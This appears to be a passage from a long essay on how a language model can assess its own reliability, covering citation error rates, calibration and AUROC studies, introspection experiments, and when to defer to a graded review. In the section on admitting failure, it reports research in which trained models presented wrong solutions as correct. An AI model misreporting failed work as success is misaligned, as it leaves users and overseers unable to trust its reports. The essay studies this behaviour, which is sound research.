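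A model usually lacks the information to determine whether its errors are separate or shared. If the two start out equally likely, six positive reports are evidence that the errors are shared, because they are about eight times as likely under the shared fault. Weighting the 77% for separate errors and the 23% for a shared fault accordingly gives 29%. A simple average would give 50% because it ignores this evidence.

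### Why a citation error rate isn't a conclusion error rate

A model's rate of worthless reports can differ from its rate of false conclusions. If 20% of its reports are worthless and the errors are independent, about 74% of lists of six reports will contain at least one worthless report. Yet after six positive reports, the probability that "yes" is wrong is only 23%, and part of that comes from the low base rate rather than the errors.

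How much one bad citation matters depends on the model's other evidence. If the model finds that one of the six trials is invented and discards it, the other five, if sound, still leave it 89% confident. But a list with no citation errors can still be badly misleading. Under the shared fault, all six trials could exist and match the model's descriptions exactly, and "yes" would still have a 77% chance of being false.

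A model should use its citation error rate to calculate how much each report counts. Subtracting the rate from its final confidence isn't justified. Lowering that confidence from 94% to 74% would be roughly right if the errors were separate, but far off if they came from a shared fault.

### Errors that lean towards "yes"

DiPaolo (2016) argues in *Higher-Order Defeat Is Object-Independent* that warnings about a person's thinking typically don't depend on what the person believes. An air traffic controller who warns a pilot about lack of oxygen doesn't need to know whether the pilot thinks she has enough fuel. The pilot should reconsider either way.

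A red light on a wall is different, because someone who already thinks the wall isn't red has no reason to change her mind.

Neutral warnings don't always lower confidence. DiPaolo imagines Ron, a Republican, and Don, a Democrat, who both underestimate the chances of political outcomes they want. Each thinks his own party is likely, but not very likely, to win the next presidential election. When they learn that they underestimate such chances, each should become more confident that his party will win. DiPaolo therefore separates whether to revise a belief from what to believe afterwards. Anyone who receives the warning should revise, whatever they believe, but what they should believe afterwards may depend on what they believed before.

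A model that learns it weighs trials badly, but not which way it errs, has a reason to reconsider both a "yes" and a "no". If the base rate is 20%, a model that was 90% confident that the supplement works should lower its confidence, and one that was 5% confident should raise it.

Evidence that a model's search favours positive trials is more like the red light. It weakens the case for answering "yes", but if the model found mostly negative trials despite that bias, it has, if anything, more reason to answer "no". This is consistent with DiPaolo's claim, which is about standard cases and allows for exceptions.

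The correction depends on which way the errors go. In the supplement example, the separate errors always produce a positive report. If they were equally likely to produce a positive or a negative one, the six reports would leave the model 86% confident instead of 77%. The difference is greater for a report of no benefit. If errors only create false positives, such a report can't be an error, so the model should give it full weight and multiply the odds by 0.4 / 0.7, or 0.57. If errors go both ways, the report might be an error, so the model should multiply the odds by 0.64 instead, which lowers them less.

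A model that knows it wrongly says "yes" more often than it wrongly says "no" should discount its positive reports but not its negative ones. Discounting both equally would weaken the negative reports, which could correct the bias. The right size for the correction is harder to determine, because tests for missed studies mostly don't report whether those studies' results differed from the rest.

### Choosing an error rate

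All of these calculations need an error rate, and nearly every published one comes from a different model, task or setting. The model's answer also belongs to many groups at once: answers by language models, answers by this particular model with search switched on, answers about supplements, and perhaps answers about supplements for which the model opened every paper. Each group may have its own error rate, and the rates themselves don't determine which one to use, a difficulty known as the reference-class problem.

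A broad group of answers provides plenty of data but can hide important differences, such as the one between medicine and mathematics in Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of dead links. A narrower group fits the question at hand better but may contain very few answers. Suppose the model got 5 of 12 supplement questions right in a test, or 42%. With so few questions, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 70%.

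The model can combine its records on both groups. If it gets 70% of health questions right in general, it can treat that broad record as equivalent to, say, 20 extra supplement questions, of which it got 14 right. Adding the 5 out of 12 gives 19 out of 32, or 59%. The number 20 is a judgment about how similar supplement questions are to health questions in general. Using 100 instead would give 67%. The choice matters less as the model's record on supplement questions grows.

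A model can allow for some differences between a test and its own situation, such as whether the tested model could search. The age of the tested model is harder to allow for. Newer models usually do better, but not on every measure, so an older model's error rate isn't a safe upper limit for a newer one. Where the model can't tell whether a rate applies, it can average over the possibilities, as Roush suggests.

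The Independence principle also limits the choice, since it rules out putting the answer in the group "where the trials really do support yes".

### Counting each error once

Once a model has checked a source, the error rate it applies should exclude the errors that the check ruled out. Suppose that 20% of reports are worthless, with 12 in every 100 resting on invented trials and 8 misreporting real ones, and that both kinds are always positive. The model looks up all six trials and finds that they exist. Removing the 12 invented reports from every 100 leaves 88, of which 8 are misreported, so the remaining error rate is 8 / 88, or about 9%. Repeating the calculation with 9% instead of 20% raises the model's confidence from 77% to 88%.

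The same mistake can happen when a model combines two kinds of error rate. A record of how often its finished answers are right already includes the effects of invented trials, missed studies and bad weighing. If the model lowers its confidence from 94% to 77% because of citation errors, then looks up how often its 77% answers are right and lowers it again, it counts the citation errors twice. It should either correct its original confidence with the overall record or work through the errors one by one. If it uses the record to go from 90% to 70%, it shouldn't then apply the record for 70% answers, because the record is based on its confidence before any correction.

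An overall record can also understate the model's current reliability because it is out of date. If the tested version never opened the papers it cited and the current one does, some of the recorded errors no longer apply. But the model can't correct for this by subtracting the citation error rate, because the number of wrong conclusions those errors caused is unknown. Someone would have to repeat the test on the version that opens the papers.

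A check should restore a model's confidence only with respect to the errors it could have caught. Opening the six papers doesn't test the search that found them, so the model's confidence should stay lower to allow for a retrieval fault affecting all six until it has searched in some other way.

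## Can a language model tell which of its own conclusions are unreliable?

If a model learns that 30% of its "yes" answers about supplements are wrong, it has a reason to be about 70% confident in each of them. But that figure doesn't show which of the answers are wrong. A model that could identify its own unreliable answers could stay confident in the rest, and its users would know which conclusions to check.

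### Knowing how often and knowing which

Researchers measure these two abilities separately. For the first, they use expected calibration error, where 0 is a perfect score. To calculate it, they group a model's answers by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group.

For the second, they use the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer from the model has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

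Suppose a model gives five answers. It is 90%, 80% and 60% confident in the three right ones, and 70% and 50% confident in the two wrong ones. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher confidence in five of them. The exception is the right answer at 60% and the wrong one at 70%. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83.

A model can do perfectly on one measure and badly on the other. Here are two models that each get seven out of ten questions right:

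| Confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 70% in all ten answers | 0 | 0.5 |
| 99% in the seven right answers, 95% in the three wrong ones | 0.29 | 1 |

The first model's confidence matches how often it is right overall, but doesn't show which answers are wrong. The second model is far too confident in its wrong answers, but anyone who compares its confidence with the correct answers will see that the answers it gives at 95% are wrong. Roush's rule, which replaces a model's confidence with its track record at that level of confidence, would therefore correct the second model's confidence. It can't help the first model, which gives 70% for all ten answers, because any rule that changes 70% to another number changes it for all of them.

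### Five kinds of self-assessment

Researchers have several ways to find out how confident a model is in an answer:

- **Stated confidence.** They ask the model how sure it is, in words or as a percentage.
- **Token probabilities.** A model writes by giving a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave the words of its answer a low probability, the answer is more likely to be wrong.
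- **Agreement across samples.** They ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and count how often the same answer comes back.
- **Self-grading.** They show the model its answer and ask whether it is correct.
- **Probes.** They record the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, while it gives answers already known to be right or wrong. They then train a small classifier to tell the two apart from those numbers.

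Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared probes, self-grading and token probabilities on small open models. These are the AUROC scores for two of the models:

| Model and type of question | Probe | Self-grading | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B, common sense | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
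| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B, common sense | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.89 |

The probe did best every time. On the common-sense questions, Mistral's self-grading was worse than chance, since it tended to rate wrong answers above right ones. So these models' internal activity held information about their errors that was missing from their self-grades. The study of medical evidence mentioned earlier found a similar gap.

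However, the probes often transfer poorly to new kinds of questions. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one set of questions and tested it on another, it usually beat chance but rarely did better than token probabilities alone. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that call for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. A probe trained on trivia may therefore be little use for judging whether a model has weighed six trials properly. To train one for that purpose, researchers would need a large collection of such judgments that they already knew to be right or wrong.

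The probe's score also depends on where in the response it measures the model's internal activity. In a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, the best place was the word "Hartford". Measuring Mistral's activity at the end of the response, rather than at the answer word, lowered the score on trivia from 0.85 to 0.71. A conclusion about a supplement depends on many sentences, so it is less clear where to measure.

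A model also cannot normally consult a probe. Agolli distinguishes between information that someone could recover from a system's internal states and information that the system can use to assess itself. A probe shows only that recoverable information exists.

Token probabilities can do very well on easier tests. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90. This doesn't show that token probabilities are better than probes, because the task was different. One of the three wrong options was unrelated to the right answer, so some mistakes were easy to avoid.

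GPT-4o's calibration error was only 0.046, but the researchers had corrected its probabilities first. They used another 1,000 questions from the same collection to find how much to flatten the probabilities, and had to flatten them a lot because the raw figures were much too extreme. To correct a model's confidence in an answer about a supplement this way, someone would first need a similar set of questions with known answers.

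### When every sample gives the same wrong answer

If a model gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, it is probably guessing. But agreement across samples doesn't show that an answer is correct, because the model can make the same mistake every time.

Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. For some questions, a model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, and sometimes it never gave the right one. Depending on the model, their probes identified these questions with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that produced many different answers.

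Agreement between a model's repeated answers is still useful for checking whether its words match its behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence that models expressed with how consistently they gave the same answer. A model should sound more confident the more consistently it repeats an answer. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with a prompt designed to help them.

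The researchers, from Yale and Google Research, then trained smaller models to do better. During training, a model gave a confidence score for each sentence and predicted how well those scores would match its consistency. The training rewarded scores that matched, and rewarded them more when the model's prediction was accurate. Another model then turned the scores into phrases such as "probably". Of two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 improved from 0.60 to 0.82 and Qwen3 from 0.54 to 0.83. They had trained on only 2,000 trivia questions, but the improvement carried over to mathematics and other subjects.

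That is encouraging, because it suggests that models can learn to report their own uncertainty and that the skill transfers better than a probe does. But the score measures how well a model's stated confidence matches the consistency of its answers, not whether the answers are true. A model that gave the same false answer 30 times out of 30 and said it was certain would get a perfect score. After training, Llama still got only 41% of the questions right. The hidden degree of belief that Smolin and Wilder found in capable models has the same limit, since a model can consistently hold a false belief and report it accurately.

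### Asking a model to check its answer

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B review its own answers to more than 7,000 trivia questions. Gemma first answered each question and stated its confidence. The researchers later showed it its answer, asked whether that answer was correct, and asked for a second one.

Gemma got 75.5% of the questions right at first. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 and a calibration error of 0.13, while its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.76 and a calibration error of 0.20. When it checked its answers, it approved 98% of the right ones but also 68% of the wrong ones.

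Out of 1,000 answers, those rates would give roughly the following:

| Gemma's verdict on its answer | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 740 | 167 | 82% |
| "Incorrect" | 15 | 78 | 16% |

Passing the check should therefore raise confidence in an answer only from about 76% to 82%, while failing it should lower confidence to 16%. Gemma's criticism of its answers was much more informative than its approval. These figures come from one model on trivia, and they don't show whether such criticism should overrule a conclusion.

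Gemma was better at spotting wrong answers that the researchers supplied, even plausible ones, than at spotting its own mistakes, probably because its own wrong answers were the ones it had already rated most likely. A conclusion that a model has drawn from six trials is also one it has already rated most likely, which makes an error in it harder for the model to spot.

The second answers were slightly better overall, with accuracy rising to 79.2%. But when Gemma replaced a wrong answer, the new one was right only about 28% to 40% of the time. Its stated confidence and token probabilities did not predict which replacements would be right. A probe of its internal activity predicted this better, but its AUROC was only 0.61.

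The same study reports a probe that predicted whether Gemma would call its own answer correct, with an AUROC of 0.986. This score does not measure how well the probe detects wrong answers. Gemma approved most of its mistakes, so even a perfect prediction of its verdicts would miss most of those mistakes.

### Whether models act on their doubts

A model might estimate its own reliability well and still not use that estimate when deciding whether to answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that they would gain one point for a right answer, lose a stated number of points for a wrong one, and score zero if they declined to answer.

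Whether a model should answer depends on its probability *c* of being right and the penalty λ for being wrong. Answering gains *c* − (1 − *c*)λ points on average, which is positive only when *c* is greater than λ / (1 + λ). With a penalty of 10 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 91% confident, and with a penalty of 100, only if it is more than 99% confident.

The models almost never declined to answer, however high the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made hardly any difference. Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence to decide which answers to count. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, this improved every model's score at high penalties. GPT-5-nano's score, for example, rose from −0.69 to almost zero.

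Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful information about their uncertainty but don't act on it. Their results on the hardest test support only part of this. Calibration errors on that test ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, and GPT-4.1-mini was 91% confident on average while getting most questions wrong. Even with the rule applied for them, all ten models scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. Much of the improvement may have come from answering fewer questions. The models included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini but none of the flagship models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

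When Kumaran and colleagues added an option to decline to their multiple-choice test and warned GPT-4o that some questions might have no correct answer, it declined 57% of the questions. It was more likely to decline questions on which it had been less confident in the earlier round, which had no such option. Confidence predicted declining far better than the difficulty of the question did.

To test whether confidence affected Gemma 3 27B's decision to answer, the researchers altered the model's internal activity. They measured how its activity differed between questions where it was more confident and questions where it was less confident, then added that difference to its activity on new questions or subtracted it. At the strongest settings, Gemma declined 7% of questions when they raised its confidence and 66.5% when they lowered it. This is good evidence that some models use an internal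 signal of confidence when deciding whether to answer.

The two studies are compatible because the results depend heavily on the instructions. Wang and colleagues' models had to work out what a penalty implied, while Kumaran and colleagues told the model to be cautious in one experiment and gave it a confidence threshold in another. The first version of the threshold instruction had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the most effective one. They also left a Llama model out of the analysis because it had declined to answer only 4% of questions.

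GPT-4o also gained less than expected from declining questions. Its accuracy was 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer and 63.7% when it had to answer all of them. Declining the same number at random would have left its accuracy at about 63.7%, so choosing which to decline added only about five points. Its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90, so declining the questions where they were lowest should have done much better. Anyone who wants to withhold a model's weakest conclusions is therefore better off recording its confidence in each one and applying a cut-off themselves, provided that they have tested that confidence on similar questions.

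### What introspection experiments show

When a person says, "I'm not sure I thought that through," we usually assume they have noticed something about their own thinking. A model can write the same sentence just because people often write it. To test whether the model has noticed something about its own thinking, researchers need to know what is happening inside it and check whether its report matches.

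In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) planted concepts in the internal activity of Claude models. In one case, he recorded a model's activity while it read text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a comparison text. In an unrelated conversation, he then told the model that he might inject a "thought", added the difference to its activity, and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It reported this before it had written anything that could have given the concept away, so it can't have worked this out by reading its own words.

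Opus 4 and 4.1 managed this about 20% of the time, and only when Lindsey injected the concept at the right place and strength. Even when they succeeded, they often added details about the experience that nobody could verify.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and then asked the model about it. The model usually said that the word was an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to the model's internal activity before the reply, it tended to say that the word was intentional. This suggests that the model's answer drew on its earlier internal state, and that changing that state could make the answer wrong.

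Agolli reports that Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so more accurately than other models trained on the same behaviour. A model therefore seems to have some information about itself that can't be learned from its outputs, but the advantage appeared only on simple tasks.

More capable models may introspect better. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, generally did best. However, the results didn't improve steadily from one model to the next, and how developers trained a model after its initial training made a large difference.

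*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines that training in open models. Before the training, Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injected concept about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Afterwards, it made no false claims but detected only 10.8% of weakly injected concepts. When the researchers suppressed the part of its activity associated with refusing requests, it detected 63.8% and made false claims in 7.3% of the trials without an injection. The training may therefore suppress a model's accurate reports about its inner states along with its false ones.

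*Latent Introspection* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In its experiments, open models usually denied that anyone had injected a concept, but the probabilities they gave to possible replies showed that the injection had registered. The paper also describes other researchers' finding that models can't reliably tell an injected concept from a matching change to the text they read. Models may detect that something is odd without being able to identify its source.

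These experiments show that a model can detect more about itself than ordinary conversation suggests, but they don't show that it can detect its own bad reasoning. An injected concept intrudes on the model's normal activity, whereas a model that overrates small trials is working as it normally does. It may have nothing unusual to notice, much like a pilot with hypoxia who feels clear-headed.

### Whether a model admits that it failed

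Even if a model detects an error, its users benefit only if the model reports it. Developers often train models by rewarding correct answers, which doesn't directly teach the models what to do when they fail.

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles that required combining four numbers to reach a target. Once the model had learned to admit failure, they rewarded only correct solutions. They repeated the procedure 20 times with different random settings. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures.

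Very small differences could produce this spread. In one experiment, the researchers changed only how they divided the calculations into batches, which affects how the computer rounds numbers. The rate of admitting failure then ranged from 19% to 85%. In another, they made ten copies of a half-trained model and varied only the randomness in later training. The copies admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures, the most extreme result of eight such tests.

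Some of the models that didn't report failure stopped, while others presented a wrong solution as correct. Across the 20 small models, these false claims of success made up 9% to 28% of failures. Across 19 versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, the range was 2% to 59%.

A model that doesn't admit a mistake may still have detected it. To admit failure, a model must check its answer, reach a point where it can comment on it, and then write the admission. On the arithmetic puzzles, the models nearly always reached that point but differed in what they did next. Inserting the paragraph break that had come before admissions in their training made them admit failure more often and more consistently. Adding a message that a checker had found the answer wrong didn't improve consistency further. Whether a model admitted failure could therefore depend more on layout than on evidence of its error.

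Feng and colleagues partly fixed the problem by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts. This made the 20 models much more alike in how often they admitted failure. It also made the smallest models worse at the puzzles, although the larger ones improved slightly.

Developers train current flagship models differently and on a much larger scale, so these percentages don't apply to them. But the study suggests that even if one version of a model reliably flags its failures, a later version that is equally good at the task may not, so each new version would need to be tested again.

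### Why a long synthesis is harder to judge

All these experiments use tasks where the researchers know the right answer, such as trivia, mathematics, puzzles or planted concepts. None of them asks a model to judge a long synthesis of conflicting studies. Orgad and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future research, and Wang and colleagues warn that confidence may behave differently on such tasks.

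Agolli also objects that these studies test whether answers are correct, not whether the reasoning behind them was sound. A model might correctly say that a supplement works after badly misjudging the trials, or wrongly say that one works after reasoning well from a misleading sample. A signal that perfectly identified correct trivia answers might not detect the bad reasoning in the first case.

Most of the methods also assess what a model has written, so they are poorly suited to finding what it left out. For example, a model could score its confidence in each sentence of its answer about the supplement. It might be 95% confident in its description of each of the six trials, and right about all of them, but a large trial it never found would have no sentence to score.

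Agreement across samples has the same limitation if every sample uses the same sources. In the earlier example of a retrieval fault that could make all six reports positive, the model should have been only 23% confident that the supplement worked. If it read the same six reports 30 times, it would probably answer "yes" 30 times. Repeating the search with different wording would be a better test, because it could find other trials that change the answer. It still wouldn't reveal a bias that every search shared, such as the absence of unpublished trials.

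Researchers could test whether models notice such gaps by giving a model all the trials from a published review in some runs and only the positive ones in others. A model with useful self-assessment would be less confident in its conclusion when it saw only the positive trials. Researchers would need to repeat the test with many reviews, because calibration error and AUROC mean little when computed from a handful of conclusions.

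Until someone has tested a model in this way, its overall confidence is weak evidence of whether a synthesis is reliable. It can answer narrower questions about its work more reliably if it has kept a record of what it did. Its search history shows whether it looked for trials that found no effect, and its list of opened pages shows whether it read the full papers or only the abstracts. The model, or anyone else who has the record, can check those facts without any insight into the model's reasoning.

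## Does doubt about its own synthesis give a model reason to adopt a graded review's conclusion?

A model that has read about other models' errors, and can't tell whether its own synthesis contains them, has a reason to be less confident that the supplement works, but not yet a reason to believe the reviewers' conclusion that it has little or no effect. If Aisha, the pilot who may be short of oxygen, stops trusting her fuel calculation, she should suspend judgment or go back to what she thought before she did it. She should adopt the opinion of a passenger who glanced at the dials only if she thinks the passenger is more likely to be right.

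A model's doubt about its own synthesis gives it reason to adopt the reviewers' conclusion only if it also has grounds to think that the reviewers are more reliable than it is on this question and that it can read their conclusion correctly. Deferring to a panel that is right 85% of the time would make a model that is right 95% of the time less accurate and a model that is right 70% of the time more accurate, regardless of any warnings either model had read. Evidence about models' errors helps a model estimate its own reliability, but not the panel's.

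Evidence that a model is unreliable can also count against deferring. If models often misreport papers they have open, a model may misreport the review as well as the trials. It also relied on its own judgment to find the review and decide it was good. The case for deferring is therefore stronger when the doubt is narrow, for example when a model has reason to think it weighs conflicting trials badly but can still find a review and report its conclusion.

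### Replacing the model's own reasons

Even if the model has good grounds to trust the panel, it still has to decide what to do with its six positive trials. Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012), which adapts Joseph Raz's account of political authority, defends preemption. On this view, the fact that an authority believes something gives a person a reason to believe it, and that reason replaces her other reasons on the question. If the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had just as much reason to believe that instead. Her justification for deferring is her own careful judgment that she will do better by adopting the authority's belief than by working out the answer herself.

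Raz's main argument concerns a person who knows that an adviser makes fewer mistakes than she does. She gives the adviser's opinion extra weight but still sometimes sides with herself. Her error rate matches the adviser's when she follows the adviser, but is as high as before when she overrules the adviser. Raz concludes that she can match the adviser's record only by never overruling the adviser.

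In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends a different version, developed with Constantin, in which the authority's verdict undercuts the layperson's reasons. He imagines a pupil, Sara, who learns that Einstein denied that two events are either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein had the same kind of experience, knew far more physics and reasoned better about it. If Sara adds her experience to his verdict, she counts it twice and moves away from the conclusion that a better thinker reached from all the evidence, so she can expect that move to be a mistake. She can no longer use her experience as evidence on this question, much as someone who learns that a red lamp is shining on a wall can no longer use its look as evidence that it is red.

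Grundmann limits this argument to cases where Sara has no reason to believe any of the following:

- She has relevant evidence that the expert lacks.
- The expert relied on considerations from outside the field.
- The evidence allows more than one equally rational answer.

In the supplement example, if the reviewers included the model's six trials and found them too weak, the model shouldn't use those trials to dispute the verdict. If the reviewers never saw one of the trials, the argument doesn't apply to that trial. The last condition may also fail, because two competent panels could assess the same trials and one could rate the certainty "moderate" and the other "low".

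### Adding to the model's own reasons

According to the total-evidence view, an authority's conclusion is strong evidence, but people should weigh it together with their other evidence. Its defenders include Jennifer Lackey, Katherine Dormandy and Christoph Jäger, who object to preemption for different reasons.

In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger objects that preemption would require people to set aside their own reasons even when they already agree with the authority. He prefers an approach he calls Socratic, in which an authority also helps people see how much their own considerations should count. A graded review can do this for a model. If the reviewers explain that they downgraded small trials because participants knew who was getting the supplement, the model can check its six trials for the same fault. It may then agree with the reviewers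 because it understands the evidence better, and not only because it trusts them.

Dormandy argues that setting aside your own good reasons for a belief makes it less secure. Suppose a botanist leading a hike identifies some flowers as gentians, and you have already read enough to think so. If the botanist turns out to be a fraud, your reading still supports the belief only if you were still relying on it. Dormandy also thinks that your reading can justify more confidence than the botanist's word alone. However, she holds that reasons against the authority's view lose all their force, because the authority has presumably taken them into account.

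Lackey's best-known objection is that someone who has set aside all her own reasons can't reject even an absurd verdict. But in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, she argues that no single policy is right in general, so people shouldn't always add an authority's reasons to their own or always replace their own reasons with the authority's.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, makes a total-evidence argument about the reverse case, where people decide whether to defer to AI systems. He proposes that an AI's output should contribute to a person's reasons without replacing them. He argues that people should defer unless the question falls outside the area where the system has proved reliable, there are signs of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or they have evidence that the system probably didn't consider.

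The same checks make sense for a model reading a graded review, but part of Lange's case against preemption doesn't apply there. He worries that someone who defers to an opaque system gives up her own reasons and gets none in return, but reviewers publish their reasons. His rule is also closer to preemption than it first appears, because the person still defers in ordinary cases.

### How often deferring and pooling get the answer right

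A simple calculation shows how much the choice between these views matters. It uses a large set of yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes". The model's synthesis is right 70% of the time and the review 85% of the time. The model reads the review's verdict correctly 95% of the time and otherwise reads it as the opposite. The three kinds of error are independent. The figures are illustrative, not estimates of how accurate reviews and models actually are.

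If the model defers, it is right when the review is right and it reads the verdict correctly. It is also right when the review is wrong and it happens to misread the verdict:

0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.815

Deferring therefore gives the right answer about 81.5% of the time, compared with 70% for the model's own synthesis.

The model could instead pool the two answers, using both to work out how confident to be. Over 10,000 questions, it would find:

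| | Model's own answer is right | Model's own answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Review's verdict, as the model reads it, is right | 5,705 | 2,445 |
| Review's verdict, as the model reads it, is wrong | 1,295 | 555 |

The two answers agree on 6,260 questions and are both right on 5,705 of those, so the model should be 91% confident when they agree. The review's verdict is right on 2,445 of the 3,740 questions where they disagree, so the model should still favour that verdict, but with only 65% confidence.

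Either way, the review's verdict is more likely to be right than wrong. A model that pools will therefore give the same yes-or-no answers as one that defers, and both will be right 81.5% of the time. In this example, preemption and the total-evidence view differ only on how confident the model should be.

The numbers also support Raz's argument. If the model kept its own answer in half of the disagreements, with no evidence about which ones to choose, it would be right only 76% of the time.

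### Scoring confidence as well as answers

To compare the two policies properly, we need a measure that takes confidence into account. Bokros, whose model Lange cites in support of the total-evidence view, judges policies only by their accuracy, as measured by the Brier score. This score is the squared difference between a person's confidence in a claim and 1 if the claim is true, or 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. An answer held with 70% confidence scores 0.09 if right and 0.49 if wrong.

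For the questions above, the average scores are:

| What the model does | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Suspends judgment on every question, at 50% | 0.250 |
| Keeps its own answer, at 70% | 0.210 |
| Adopts the review's verdict, at 81.5% | 0.151 |
| Pools, at 91% or 65% | 0.135 |

Suspending judgment does worst, so a model that responds to warnings by taking no view discards useful information. Most of the improvement comes from using the review at all. Pooling adds a smaller gain because it makes the model less confident when the verdict is more likely to be wrong.

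Arnon Keren suggests that a layperson can reduce errors by suspending judgment in some cases where she and the expert disagree. Bokros replies that she could benefit only if she could tell when the expert was wrong, in which case the expert wouldn't be her superior on those questions. But if their errors are independent, disagreement is itself a sign that the expert may be wrong. On the questions where the model and the review disagree, suspending judgment, as Keren suggests, scores 0.250 (lower is better), very slightly better than full deference, which stays at 81.5% confidence and scores 0.252. Confidence of 65% does better than both, at 0.226.

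This case is a problem for Dormandy's asymmetry. If agreement raised the model's confidence to 91% and disagreement left it at 81.5%, its average confidence would be about 87.5%, but it would be right only 81.5% of the time. If agreement raises the model's confidence, disagreement has to lower it. Dormandy could reply that the authority has already considered the reasons against its view, but then it has probably considered the reasons in favour too.

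Bokros thinks that full deference is right only for someone who is certain that the authority is her superior. Anyone less certain should take a weighted average:

new confidence = *w* × authority's confidence + (1 − *w*) × own confidence

Here *w* is the probability she gives to the authority being superior. Suppose the supplement has an 18.5% chance of working given the review's verdict, as the model reads it, and a 70% chance according to the model's own synthesis. If the model is 90% sure that the reviewers are more reliable, the weighted average is 0.9 × 18.5% + 0.1 × 70%, or about 24%.

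Bokros concludes that the total-evidence view is right in nearly all real cases, because the deferring person's own opinion now has some influence. But the rule takes an average, which can't exceed the higher of the two figures. If the review and the model both answered "yes", the rule would give about 80%, while pooling gives 91%. Bokros restricts the rule to people whose evidence the authority already has. When the model's errors are independent of the review's, its answer is extra evidence and should not be averaged with the review's.

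### When both answers rest on the same studies

If a model and a panel read the same trials, their errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Suppose that on 10% of questions the published studies point the wrong way and mislead both, and that on the other 90% their errors are independent. The overall figures stay at 85% for the review, 70% for the model and 95% for the model reading the review correctly. Deferring is still right 81.5% of the time, but the model should now be 85% confident in the review's verdict when its own answer agrees and 73% confident when it doesn't.

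The same misleading studies could explain why the model and the panel agree, so their agreement has become less reassuring. Disagreement has also become less worrying, because it usually means that one of them weighed the studies badly, more likely the model.

Preemption is most plausible at the far end of this range. Suppose the model's answer matches the panel's conclusion 79% of the time, whether or not the panel is right. The model would still be right 70% of the time. But if there were no doubt about what the panel had concluded, the model's answer would add no evidence about whether the panel was right, and the model should be 85% confident in the panel's conclusion whether or not its own answer matched. Its position would be like Sara's, because the panel has already used all the information that the model's answer reflects.

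The model isn't certain what the panel concluded, however, because it misreads 5% of verdicts. Even here, disagreement should lower its confidence, since it may be a sign of misreading:

| How the errors are related | Confidence in the review's verdict if the model's answer agrees | Confidence if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 91% | 65% |
| The same studies mislead both on 10% of questions | 85% | 73% |
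| The model's answer adds nothing to the panel's actual conclusion | 84% | 74% |

The dispute between preemption and the total-evidence view therefore depends largely on whether the reviewers have already made good use of what the model knows. A model can often check this, because reviewers list the studies they included and those they rejected. If all six of its trials are on those lists, it should treat its "yes" as adding little. If none of them are, it should find out why before deciding how much weight to give them.

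### When the model misreads the review

Deferring helps only if the model reads the review accurately enough. If reading accuracy falls from 95% to 70%, the model is right 0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 64% of the time. This is worse than the 70% it would get from its own synthesis, even though the review is as good as before. With these figures, deferring is worthwhile only if the model reads the verdict correctly at least 79% of the time.

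Pooling allows for this. If reading accuracy is 70% and errors are independent, the model should be 81% confident when the two answers agree. When they disagree, it should keep its own answer with 57% confidence.

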